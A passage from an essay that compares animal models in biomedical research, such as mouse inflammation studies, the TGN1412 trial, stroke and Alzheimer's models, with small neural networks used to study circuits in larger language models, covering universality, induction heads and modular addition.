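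| Compensation | Ablate the copying heads and look for others that take over | Ability to change internal values during a run |

Copying is the obvious place to begin, because it comes late and GPT-2 medium already seemed to differ from GPT-2 small there. Outsiders studying a closed model can make only the first comparison, which is weak evidence about the mechanism because quite different mechanisms could produce the same errors.

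Even with full access, bottlenecks are hard to find. Every later layer can read what a component adds to the residual stream, so information about the repeated name can bypass any one head. The only guaranteed bottleneck is the whole stream, at every position in the text, between one layer and the next. Comparing it between two models would mean interpreting thousands of numbers per token, which the models may use in entirely different ways.

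Compensation can also hide a stage that the model normally uses. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads made up for the ablated name movers, much as the rats' livers made up for the blocked enzyme. A researcher who saw little change after a similar ablation in a frontier model might wrongly conclude that it has no name movers. Toxicologists have learned from many earlier comparisons that metabolism often varies between species, but interpretability researchers know little about which stages of a circuit tend to change with model size.

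The more of these comparisons researchers make, the closer they come to analysing the large model directly. The small network then serves mainly to suggest where to look, which is the role LaFollette and Shanks accept for animals. The circle is less of a problem than in medicine, though, because for researchers with access to the large model, the missing tests are expensive rather than unethical. Process tracing is most useful when a team has the resources to check a few stages of the large model but not to work out the whole circuit from scratch.

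### Specimens and representations

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of inference this is. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, contrast laboratory organisms with models such as Vito Volterra's equations for predators and prey. When fishing in the Adriatic almost stopped during the First World War, predatory fish became relatively more common. Volterra explained this with two equations in which predators reduce the prey and prey sustain the predators. Because he had chosen every feature of the equations, he could judge directly which features the sea shared.

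Fruit flies, by contrast, began as wild animals, and biologists treat them as specimens of a wider class. On Levy and Currie's view, generalizing from a specimen is justified by evidence that the class is uniform in the relevant way. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, for example, worked out how nerve impulses arise in the squid. They suggested that the detailed mechanism might be general because earlier experiments had shown that sodium and potassium affect the nerves of frogs, crustaceans and other organisms in similar ways. Shared ancestry can also be a reason to think a class is uniform.

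A small language model is a specimen, even though people built it, because it belongs to the class of transformers trained on text. The early case for induction heads resembled the one for the squid, combining detailed ablations in small models with broad similarities in how small and large models developed. A toy-task network is closer to Volterra's equations. Its designer chose the task, and has to show feature by feature that a frontier model resembles the network in the ways that matter. Levy and Currie recognize that living things can also play this role, as when a biologist bred flour beetles to study how selection acts on groups in general, not just in beetles. Generalizing from small networks to frontier models therefore requires evidence that mechanisms are uniform across sizes, while generalizing from an artificial task requires an explicit comparison of features.

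Specimens can also be unrepresentative because of how researchers chose them. Levy and Currie discuss the complaint that biologists favour species that are easy to experiment on, which tend to lack features such as complex life cycles. Interpretability researchers often choose networks because the networks take few resources to study, which creates a similar risk.

*Model Organisms as Scientific Representations* (Sartori, 2023) defends the opposing view that organisms represent their targets just as other scientific models do. On this view, an inference needs a "key", a rule that translates a property of the model into a property of the target, as a map's scale converts centimetres into kilometres. Researchers must specify the key before they can ask whether the resulting claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which the organism only carries the model,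 which consists of the parts that researchers select and interpret. A circuit fits that description well because it is a selected part of a network.

Sartori's requirement is more pressing for networks than for animals. Anatomists can easily find the human counterpart of a rat's liver, but nothing marks which heads in another model correspond to GPT-2 small's name movers. How well GPT-2 medium matches GPT-2 small depends on the key. The two models match if a name mover is any head that directly affects the choice of name, but they match only in part if it must also attend to the names. The looser key makes a match easier to find, but it leaves researchers less able to predict what ablating those heads will do.

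## Conserved molecular pathways and mechanisms that recur across networks

Anatomists can match a rat's liver to a human one because both species inherited the organ from a common ancestor. Biologists call a gene, pathway or function conserved when several species have kept it since their lineages split. A pathway is a series of molecules that act on one another to pass on a signal or make a product. The lineages of mice and humans split about 85 million years ago, yet almost 99% of mouse genes have a human equivalent, according to *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research using gene set enrichment analysis* (Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues, 2016).

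Convergence means that the same function appears without a common origin. Octopuses and humans both have eyes in which a lens focuses an image on a retina, but their last common ancestor had no such eye. The two eyes differ in ways that hardly affect what they do. In humans, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot. In octopuses, the fibres run behind the retina.

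Two species that inherited a part from a common ancestor are likely to share even its arbitrary details, while two that evolved it separately can be expected to share only the details its function requires. Neither kind of similarity guarantees that two species will respond alike to a drug, because they can share a gene but use it in different cells or at different times, or connect it to different things.

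### Two readings of the same inflammation data

Inflammation is a difficult test for mouse models. By 2013, researchers had run nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs meant to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients, and every trial had failed. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) asked whether mice and patients respond to injury with the same genes.

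The team measured gene expression (how actively cells use each gene) in white blood cells. The human samples came from 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 with burns, and four healthy volunteers given a low dose of endotoxin, a bacterial poison. Each of the three conditions had a mouse model with 16 treated animals and 16 controls. The team identified about 5,500 genes whose expression at least doubled or halved in people. It had data on the mouse counterparts of 4,918 of these genes, and compared the size and direction of the changes between the two species.

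| Comparison | R² | Genes changing in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Human injuries and human burns | 0.91 | 97% |
| Human endotoxin and human injuries or burns | 0.47 | 88% |
| Mouse models and human conditions | 0.00–0.09 | 47–63% |
| Mouse models with one another | 0.00–0.13 | 39–63% |

R² is the share of variation in one set of changes that the other accounts for. Two unrelated sets would agree in direction about half the time, so the mouse models did little better than chance.

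Takao and Miyakawa (2015) reanalysed the same data and concluded that the mouse responses "greatly" rather than "poorly" mimic the human ones. They kept only genes whose expression changed significantly in both species. Among those, 77 to 93% changed in the same direction, and the rank correlations between mouse and human ranged from 0.43 to 0.68.

Part of the contrast arises because Seok and colleagues reported R², while Takao and Miyakawa reported unsquared correlations. A press release carried by Medical Xpress (2014) gives an R of 0.14 to 0.28 for genes chosen by their change in humans, and 0.36 to 0.59 for genes that changed in both species. Squaring the second range gives 0.13 to 0.35, so even among the genes most favourable to the mouse, the mouse changes account for at most about a third of the human variation.

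The rest comes from the choice of genes. Suppose that 100 genes change in patients, that 30 of these also change in mice, and that 26 of the 30 change in the same direction in both species. The other 70 barely change in mice, so measurement error determines which way they appear to move, and about 35 match by chance. Counting all 100 genes gives 61% agreement, and counting only the 30 gives 87%. (The numbers are invented, but both percentages fall within the published ranges.) The first figure measures how well mice reproduce what happens in patients, and the second measures how often the genes agree in direction when they respond in both species. A team with only mouse data can't rely on the second figure to choose a drug target, because identifying the 30 genes requires human data.

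*Conserved gene regulation during acute inflammation between zebrafish and mammals* reports the same effect in another species. Gene responses in fish and mammals correlated poorly when the researchers chose genes by their response in the mammal, and much better when they chose only genes that responded in both.

Weidner and colleagues tried to avoid selecting genes by ranking every gene by how much its expression changed, then testing whether the members of a known pathway cluster near the top or bottom of the ranking. They applied this method to eight human and nine mouse studies and asked how well the pathways active in one study predicted those active in another. Between human studies, the average predictive value was 61%, and 96% of comparisons were statistically significant. Between human and mouse studies, the corresponding figures were 48% and 57%. The team also concluded that Takao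 and Miyakawa's method of selecting genes tends to overstate the match between mice and humans. When they extended that method to more datasets, 121 of 137 comparisons were significant, so it could not distinguish good mouse models from bad ones.

The method could distinguish between mouse models. Mice that researchers had infected by injecting the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, or by puncturing the gut, matched most of the human studies, with an average agreement of 62%. Mice that had received endotoxin through a stomach tube did not match at all. Agreement between one mouse study and another averaged only 44%, lower than between mice and humans. Species differences cannot explain disagreement among mice, so much of it must come from how researchers made the animals ill.

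Seok and colleagues list other differences between the mice and the patients that have little to do with which genes the species share. The mice had burns over 25% of their bodies, while the patients had burns over a median of 53%. Researchers could not keep mice with much larger burns alive because there is no intensive care for mice. Gene expression returned to normal within hours to four days in mice, but took one to six months or more in patients. Mice also tolerate endotoxin far better than people do. The lethal dose for most mouse strains is 5 to 25 milligrams per kilogram, whereas 0.00003 milligrams per kilogram has reportedly sent a person into shock.

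The more recent *A single-cell cytokine dictionary of human peripheral blood* avoids some of these complications by looking at how one type of immune cell responds to one cytokine at a time. Cytokines are the proteins that immune cells use to signal to one another. In one type of white blood cell exposed to interferon-beta, the median correlation was 0.78 between human donors and 0.19 between mice and humans. The gap was similar for other cytokines and cell types. The human cells were in a dish and the mouse cells in living animals, so species is still not the only difference, but the result is closer to Seok and colleagues' view than to Takao and Miyakawa's.

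Interpretability researchers face the same choice when they compare circuits. They can list the attention heads that matter in the large model, look for each one in the small model, and count every missing head against the small model. Or they can compare only the heads they have matched, but then the agreement will look good however many heads have no match.

### The same receptor in monkeys and humans

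Gene expression is a broad measure, while a drug usually acts on one molecule. The molecule targeted by the antibody TGN1412 was conserved, but animal tests still did not predict the drug's harmful effects in humans.

T cells are white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally needs two signals to activate, one through its main receptor and one through a receptor called CD28. Ordinary antibodies that attach to CD28 do not activate the cell by themselves. TGN1412 was a superagonist, an antibody that attaches to a different part of CD28 and activates T cells without the first signal. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (Waibler, Sender and colleagues, 2008) recounts that similar antibodies in rats and mice mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system. TeGenero, which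 developed TGN1412, hoped it would treat autoimmune disease.

TeGenero then tested TGN1412 in cynomolgus monkeys, giving up to 50 milligrams per kilogram once a week for four weeks. Some cytokines rose moderately, but the monkeys showed no signs of harm. For the first human trial, the company chose a dose 500 times smaller, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram.

On 13 March 2006, in London, six healthy young men received that dose and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* that within 90 minutes all six treated men had a severe inflammatory reaction, with headache, muscle pain and nausea. Eight hours after the infusion, their lymphocyte counts (lymphocytes are the group of cells that includes T cells) had fallen by about 97%. By 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged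 lungs, failing kidneys and blood clotting throughout the body. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

Waibler and colleagues note that the parts of the CD28 receptor outside and inside the cell are completely conserved between monkeys and humans, so the receptor itself does not explain why the two species responded differently. When the researchers exposed T cells to superagonists in the laboratory, levels of calcium, one of the signals that switch a T cell on, rose in the human cells and stayed high, for more than six hours with one of the two antibodies. The human cells then released large amounts of inflammatory cytokines. Monkey T cells showed no such sustained response.

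Later work traced the reaction to effector memory T cells, which remain after earlier infections and can respond quickly to new ones. In humans these cells carry the receptor CD28. In macaques, the group that includes cynomolgus monkeys, the cells lose CD28 as they mature, as *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* explains. Laboratory mice and rats also failed to predict the reaction, because they live in such clean conditions that they meet no infections and never develop the cells.

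This explanation may be incomplete. *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody design, points out that the drug could activate a cell only if its other end, the Fc region, was also engaged, and suggests that researchers underestimated this requirement.

A conserved part can therefore belong to a system that has otherwise changed. TeGenero's comparison of how the drug binds to its receptor was correct, but the species differed in what happened after binding. As with the rodents, two systems may also differ because of what they have been exposed to, not only because of how they are built.

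Finding an induction head in a frontier model is like finding the same receptor in another species. The effect of ablating the head depends on which later components use its output, and how. This can vary even within one model. In GPT-2 small, for example, induction heads act as pointers in the circuit for the John and Mary task.

### Networks without a common ancestor

Two language models that start from separate random parameters usually share the transformer design, much of their training text, and the objective of predicting the next token. Neither inherits anything from the other, so if both develop induction heads, they do so by convergence.

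Some models do descend from others, because developers often make a new model by training an existing one further, starting with all of its parameters. A circuit that survives the further training is conserved in nearly the biological sense, and may be in the same attention heads. But each model in a suite such as Pythia starts from its own random parameters, so shared ancestry cannot support an inference from the smallest model to the largest.

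The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a lack of shared evolutionary history as a serious problem for neural networks that stand in for people or animals, because it leaves unclear which systems the results apply to. The problem is much less serious when a small network stands in for a larger one. An octopus and a human share few of the pressures that shaped their eyes, whereas two language models may have learned from nearly identical text by the same procedure. Still, convergence supports a weaker inference than shared ancestry would. We can reasonably expect a useful function to recur, along with the details it requires, but not the arbitrary details.

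### The universality hypothesis and its tests

Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* (2020) that different networks learn analogous features and circuits, a claim they called universality. Their evidence was a few features, such as curve detectors, seen in several image-recognition networks, and they presented the claim as speculative. In a passage quoted in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025), they imagine that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

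Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested the idea on a toy task in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Carrying out one reordering and then another is equivalent to a single reordering, which the network has to identify. Mathematicians can represent each reordering as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices combines the two reorderings, and several different sets of matrices work. The team concluded that the networks had all learned this general method. But which sets of matrices a network used, and the order in which it learned them, varied from one training run to the next.

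Researchers also disagreed about the general method. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues examined networks trained on the same kind of task and described a different algorithm, based on sorting the elements into subsets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then tried to unify the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). They turned their explanation into a mathematical proof of how accurate each network must be. For the group of 120 reorderings, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of their trained networks. The other networks may work the same way, but the explanation was not complete enough to prove it. If researchers can disagree for this long about networks with a single hidden layer, it is hard to establish that a language model uses the same algorithm as another network.

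*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) was an early test of whether neurons recur across language models. It ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds, and looked for pairs of neurons (single MLP units) in different models that responded to the same inputs. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had consistent counterparts. Most of those had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular token or making a certain set of next tokens more likely.

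The models may still have more than 5% of their mechanisms in common, because a search that compares neurons one at a time would miss a feature that one model represents in a single neuron and the other spreads over dozens. Researchers therefore often use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity down into many features, only a few of them active at once. But the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on the random seed used to train it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same language model, Llama 3 8B, with different seeds. In one set of 131,000 features, only about 30% were shared across seeds. A count of the features that two models have in common will therefore partly reflect random variation in how the autoencoders were trained.

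"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes a bolder version of universality, in which the internal representations of networks converge on a common statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, did the same for its caption in the language model, and measured the overlap between the two lists. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the overlap was still small, reaching about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper leaves open whether that indicates strong alignment with a lot of noise or weak alignment.

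Later tests have had mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues learned to translate one text model's representations into another's without any examples of the same text in both. The translations had cosine similarities as high as 0.92 with the true representations, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This would be impossible unless the two models arranged texts in similar ways. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that common measures of similarity rise with the width and depth of the networks, whether or not the networks have more in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed on which items are near neighbours.

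That correction matters for comparing small networks with large ones. The hypothesis is about representations, but Trott suggests that if it is correct, larger and better models might also converge on similar mechanisms. This is plausible, but it is a further step. Two models could both represent "Paris" as close to "London" and still use different attention heads to identify which city a sentence is about. Even if the suggestion is right, convergence among large models would not show that small ones already use the same mechanisms.

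### One rhythm from many circuits

The hardest case for universality is the pyloric rhythm in a lobster's stomach. A few nerve cells produce this steady rhythm, which makes groups of muscles contract in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit. All had the same wiring diagram, but they differed in the strengths of the connections and the electrical properties of the cells.

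About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range that biologists had recorded in real lobsters. Their parameters differed considerably. A connection could be strong in one version and weak in another, yet the two rhythms were almost indistinguishable because other properties compensated. The researchers suggested that real animals of the same species may vary in the same way.

So two circuits can have the same output, parts and wiring diagram and still work differently. The difference may show only when someone intervenes. For example, blocking one connection might stop the rhythm in an animal that depends on it but barely affect another animal. A circuit like this is a good exemplar because it shows how such rhythms can arise, but it is risky as a surrogate for another animal's circuit. The result also comes from a simulation of a very small system, so we can't infer from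 it how many solutions are available to a trained transformer. Training does not sample parameters evenly, and it may reach some solutions far more often than others.

Trott cites this work as evidence that biological circuits vary, and adds that neuroscientists still make general claims. They classify cells by what they do, which genes they express, when they are active and what they connect to, and they generalize using whichever of these classifications proves reliable.

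### Five ways in which two circuits can match

Trott proposes a similar list for networks, with five ways in which two models can have "the same" circuit. Researchers who claim that two circuits are the same need to say which one they mean, because a head's position within its layer is arbitrary.

| Axis | What has to match | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the component does, wherever it is | Heads that fit the definition appear in models of various sizes |
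| Position | The layer, counted absolutely or as a fraction of the model's depth | They tend to occupy similar relative depths |
| Development | When the component appears during training | They follow similar courses in different models |
| Relations | How it interacts with other components | They work with a previous token head |
| Configuration | The region or shape it occupies in the space of parameters or activations | Trott lists none |

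Trott thinks function is probably the only axis that two circuits must share to count as doing the same thing, and treats similarity on the others as extra grounds for confidence. Circuits can match on one axis and differ on another. Trott found that previous token heads in the Pythia models appeared at similar times in different training runs but often in different layers.

Not all of the evidence in the table is independent. A head counts as part of an induction circuit only if it works with a previous token head, so the match in relations is true by definition, as Trott acknowledges. Finding that match again in a new model adds no evidence beyond the functional match.

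Which axes matter depends on the claim. Deciding when to inspect a model during training requires the developmental axis but not position. Predicting the effect of an ablation requires mainly function and relations. A larger model with equally good name movers but no backup heads would match GPT-2 small on function but respond quite differently to losing its name movers, much as humans and monkeys responded differently despite having the same receptor.

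Trott's list is better for describing similarities between circuits researchers have already examined than for predicting whether an unexamined model will contain a similar circuit. That prediction requires some idea of what makes a mechanism recur.

### Does serving next-token prediction make a mechanism recur?

Trott suggests that the best candidates have a function that concerns the tokens themselves and clearly helps to predict the next one, and that researchers have not defined them through abstract human concepts. Induction heads meet both criteria. Text repeats itself, so whatever followed a word last time is a good guess for what follows it now. Trott also favours mechanisms that can work at a more abstract level, as when an induction head responds to a word of the same kind and not only to an exact repetition, because these may help to explain more complicated behaviour.

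The idea is reasonable, but the evidence is one-sided. Trott chose induction heads and previous token heads as cases that fit the criterion, and both recur. A proper test would also include mechanisms that fit badly, to see whether they recur less often. Gurnee and colleagues came closer to a test by selecting neurons that recur and only then examining what they did. Many were tied to particular tokens or positions, as the criterion would predict. Others responded to the topic or language of a passage, so recurrence is not limited to the token level.

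It is also unclear what would count as a bad fit. A language model's initial training rewards only prediction, so almost any mechanism it produces must help with prediction somewhere. Copying "Mary" at the end of the sentence about John is next-token prediction, but GPT-2 medium did not seem to do it in quite the same way as GPT-2 small.

The group-operation networks suggest that a mechanism's usefulness is not enough to predict whether it will recur. Everything useful in those networks serves the training objective directly, yet different runs produced different circuits because several sets of matrices did the job equally well. If a function is useful, a network is likely to acquire some way of performing it, but whether two networks acquire the same way depends on how many good ways there are. Induction seems to leave fewer options, at least in ordinary transformers, which need heads in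 two layers for it. A better predictor would account for both how often a mechanism helps and how hard it would be to get the same benefit by other means. Nobody has yet measured that difficulty for a range of circuits.

Even the improved version would apply best to what a model learns in its initial training. Developers later train frontier models with rewards for following instructions, refusing some requests and completing long tasks. We have no reason to expect a mechanism that developed under those rewards to recur in a small model that never received them, just as we would not expect a laboratory mouse that had never had an infection to develop the cells that made six volunteers ill.

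## Induced diseases in animals and toy tasks in networks

Researchers who give an animal a disease decide what causes it, how suddenly it begins, how old the animal is and what other illnesses the animal has. Most experiments need those decisions because laboratories can't wait for enough animals to develop the disease naturally at the same time. But patients' illnesses develop differently, and that difference can make a treatment fail even when the animal and humans share the relevant biology. Interpretability researchers make similar decisions when they invent a task and train a network only on that task.

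### Strokes in young, healthy rodents

In an ischaemic stroke, a blocked artery starves part of the brain of blood. Researchers reproduce this in rats and mice by blocking an artery. By 2010, laboratories had reported about 500 treatments that protected animals from the damage, according to van der Worp, Howells and colleagues (2010) in *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* Only aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase, given very early, had worked in patients.

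| | Animal studies | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Almost always young | Mostly elderly |
| High blood pressure | Modelled in about 10% of studies | Up to 75% |
| High blood sugar | Diabetes modelled in under 1% of studies | Up to 68% |
| Start of treatment | Median of 10 minutes after the stroke | Usually hours |
| Main outcome | Volume of dead tissue after 1 to 3 days | Ability to function after 3 months |

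The 10-minute median comes from animal studies of five drugs that had also gone through 21 clinical trials with more than 12,000 patients. One drug, tirilazad, protected animals that received it within 10 minutes. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga point out that patients can hardly ever get treatment that fast. The human trials allowed up to five hours before treatment, and tirilazad failed.

No row in the table describes a difference between rat and human brains. A team could close most of the gaps and still use rats, by treating old rats with high blood pressure several hours after the stroke. These rats would suffer for longer, which makes the more realistic experiment harder to justify. It is also uncertain how much the added realism would help. Stroke researchers and drug companies drew up stricter standards for animal studies in 1999, and by 2012 translation to patients had not improved, although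 many studies still lacked basic protections against bias.

### Mice with Alzheimer's mutations

In Alzheimer's disease, a protein fragment called amyloid-beta forms plaques between brain cells, and another protein, tau, forms tangles inside them. Mice do not develop plaques naturally, so since 1995 researchers have given them human genes with mutations that cause an inherited form of the disease. Only 1 to 2% of patients have that form, according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* (Fedele, 2023). In other patients, the disease seems to result from a mixture of genetic variants, age, other illnesses and environment.

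The engineered disease also develops differently. Collins and Greenfield (2024), in *Rodent Models of Alzheimer's Disease*, note that the 1995 mouse makes ten times the normal amount of the protein that amyloid comes from. A later strain has five mutations, although patients with even two are very rare. Its amyloid rises when the mouse is six weeks old, whereas in people the rise can begin twenty years before any symptoms. Most mice with only the amyloid mutations never develop tau tangles or widespread cell death. Collins and Greenfield work for the company Neuro-Bio and argue for a rival rodent model, but Fedele describes the same missing features.

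Lowering amyloid almost completely reversed the memory problems in these mice. The first amyloid vaccine tested in patients, AN1792, caused brain inflammation in 6% of them, and the trial stopped early. The 59 people who produced antibodies did no better than the placebo group on most tests a year later. In a six-year follow-up, vaccinated patients still progressed to severe dementia despite having less amyloid. The antibody bapineuzumab showed no overall benefit for memory or daily life in two trials with about 2,200 patients in all. Another antibody, solanezumab, also produced no meaningful improvement in two trials.

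Researchers disagree about the newer antibodies. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Cochrane Review* (2026) describes an analysis of 17 antibody trials, with 20,342 participants, that found "trivial" effects on cognition. Cassella (2026), in *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why*, relays the World Alzheimer Report's more hopeful conclusion that new drugs modestly slow decline in early disease. Even if that report is right, patients have not recovered as the mice did.

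The mouse is a reasonable model of amyloid build-up but a poor one of the dementia that most patients have. Several of the drugs that clear amyloid from mouse brains also clear it from human brains. But less amyloid did not lead to better memory in patients as it did in mice, perhaps because amyloid does not drive most human cases, or because patients start treatment after too much damage.

The standard mouse model of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement, carries 23 copies of a mutated human gene found in about 3% of patients. Van der Worp and colleagues warn that so many copies may make the disease too aggressive for almost any drug to affect survival. The mice may also be prone to infections, and several of the drugs that seemed to help them were antibiotics or anti-inflammatories, which may have been treating an illness other than ALS.

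### Grafted tumours and the cancers of pet dogs

To test cancer drugs, researchers often graft human tumour cells under the skin of mice that have no working immune system, since a healthy mouse would reject them. The tumour grows within weeks, usually in a part of the body where it would never have started, and without the immune cells that surround a patient's tumour. *Relationships between drug activity in NCI preclinical in vitro and in vivo models and early clinical trials* (Johnson et al., 2001) compared graft results with trial results for 39 drugs. A drug's success against grafts of one type of cancer was mostly a poor predictor of whether it worked against that type in patients. But drugs that worked in at least a third of the graft models were more likely to work against some human cancer.

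Researchers can also graft mouse tumours into mice with normal immune systems, and these have misled them too. Boehm and colleagues (1997), in *Antiangiogenic therapy of experimental cancer does not induce acquired drug resistance*, treated such mice with repeated courses of endostatin, a protein that stops tumours from growing blood vessels. Eventually the tumours stopped coming back. When Kulke and colleagues gave endostatin to 42 patients with neuroendocrine tumours, in a phase 2 trial published in 2006, no patient's tumour shrank enough to count as a response. (China approved a modified version for lung cancer in 2005.)

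Pet dogs with cancer offer an alternative to animals with induced disease. *Cytokine delivery and targeting strategies in pet dogs with cancer* notes that their tumours arise spontaneously in the presence of a working immune system, and that the dogs are genetically varied and live in the same surroundings as people. Several canine cancers have no agreed standard treatment, so vets can ethically offer an experimental one.

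Osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, is the best-known example. More than 10,000 dogs a year develop it in the United States, compared with fewer than 1,000 people, according to *Clinical, pathologic and molecular findings in 2 Rottweiler littermates with appendicular osteosarcoma*. In both species it tends to appear in the long bones of the limbs and spread quickly to the lungs. *Phase 2 trial (NCI-COTC030) of adjuvant inhaled recombinant human IL-15* reports that survival has barely improved in either species for 40 years. One drug, mifamurtide, did carry over from dogs to people. It stimulates the immune system and prolonged the lives of dogs with osteosarcoma, and European regulators approved it for people in 2009, though the FDA did not.

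Dogs and humans still differ when a disease arises naturally in both. Osteosarcoma is most common in humans between the ages of 10 and 14, during rapid growth, while in dogs it mainly affects large breeds. *The tumor microenvironment of metastatic osteosarcoma in the human and canine lung* describes a study in which dogs' T cells responded less strongly to stimulation than human ones did, and their macrophages (another type of immune cell) responded more strongly. These differences matter for the immune treatments that researchers most want to test in dogs. We also have no success rate for dog trials to compare with the rates for rodents.

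### Laboratory mice born to wild mothers

How natural an animal model is can also depend on how the animal lived. For *Laboratory mice born to wild mice have natural microbiota* (2019), Rosshart, Herz and colleagues transferred embryos of the most common laboratory strain into wild female mice. The pups, which the team called wildlings, had the genes of laboratory mice but picked up bacteria, fungi and viruses from their wild mothers.

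The team then repeated two treatments that had looked good in laboratory rodents but harmed people. The first was an antibody of the same kind as TGN1412. Such antibodies multiply regulatory T cells in ordinary laboratory rodents, but in wildlings this one raised inflammatory cytokines instead, as TGN1412 had in the six volunteers. The second treatment blocks TNF, a cytokine involved in septic shock. Fiege and Langlois (2022) recount in *Embracing the heterogeneity of natural viruses in mouse studies* that it saved ordinary laboratory mice but increased deaths among both wildlings and patients.

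Because the wildlings and the ordinary mice had the same genes, the difference in outcome must have come from their microbes and the immune systems that developed in response. This is good evidence that part of the apparent difference between species came from how the mice were raised. It is weaker evidence that wildlings predict human responses in general, because the team knew both human results in advance and both were failures. An animal that responded badly to every immune drug would have passed the same two tests, so wildlings also need testing with drugs that work in people.

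### What a natural animal costs in control

Fiege and Langlois compare several ways of giving mice a more natural history. Wild-caught mice are the most natural, but researchers do not know their ages or past infections, and their genes vary. Another method is to house laboratory mice with pet shop mice for 60 days. About 22% of the laboratory mice die during that time. Across hundreds of mice, the team found 153 different combinations of infections, so two animals in the same experiment could have quite different histories. The most controlled method is to infect laboratory mice with a few known viruses and worms in sequence, which takes 15 to 22 weeks and omits everything else a wild mouse would encounter.

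Wildlings keep the standard laboratory genes, but producing them requires surgery and they need separate housing. *A facility for laboratory mice with a natural microbiome at Charité* describes a facility for them that the Berlin hospital spent four years planning. Rosshart's group has since tried a cheaper method. In *Laboratory mice engrafted with natural gut microbiota possess a wildling-like phenotype*, Runge, von Zedtwitz and colleagues (2025) gave one dose of wildling gut contents to one laboratory mouse in a cage of five. Within 28 days, all five had gut bacteria like those of wildlings. In the colon, 1,422 genes differed in activity between the treated mice and ordinary ones, but only two differed between the treated mice and wildlings. The treated mice lack wild microbes on the skin and in the lungs, and they acquired their gut microbes as adults. The group has not yet shown that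 these mice reproduce the two failures seen in humans.

Artificial conditions do not always provide the control that researchers expect. Runge and colleagues found that laboratory mice from different suppliers had clearly different gut bacteria, and that wild microbes made them more alike. Van der Worp and colleagues report that rats of a single inbred strain end up with very different amounts of brain damage after the same stroke operation, partly because surgeons do not block the artery equally well each time. The wildlings also show that an animal model can be natural in some respects and not others. Researchers changed the microbes but kept the genes, so they could tell what made the difference.

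### How a small network adds modulo 113

Addition is a good test of how training on an artificial task affects a network's mechanisms, because researchers have studied it both in networks trained on toy tasks and in models trained on text.

In modular addition, totals wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized those pairs. Much later, and quite suddenly, it began to answer the others correctly, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The team worked out the method it had learned:

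1. Place each number on several circles. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. Add the angles. The attention and MLP steps multiply the stored values to get, for example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. Score every possible answer c by adding up cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over the circles. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

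The same method with modulus 7 and two circles gives these scores for 5 + 4:

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Circle 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

On the first circle alone, the right answer, 2, scores highest, but 1 and 3 are close behind. The second circle has different runners-up, so adding it widens the lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With modulus 113, the runner-up on a single circle would score 0.998, too close to the top score for a confident answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five circles, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any of these hurt its performance, and removing all the other frequencies from its activity improved it.

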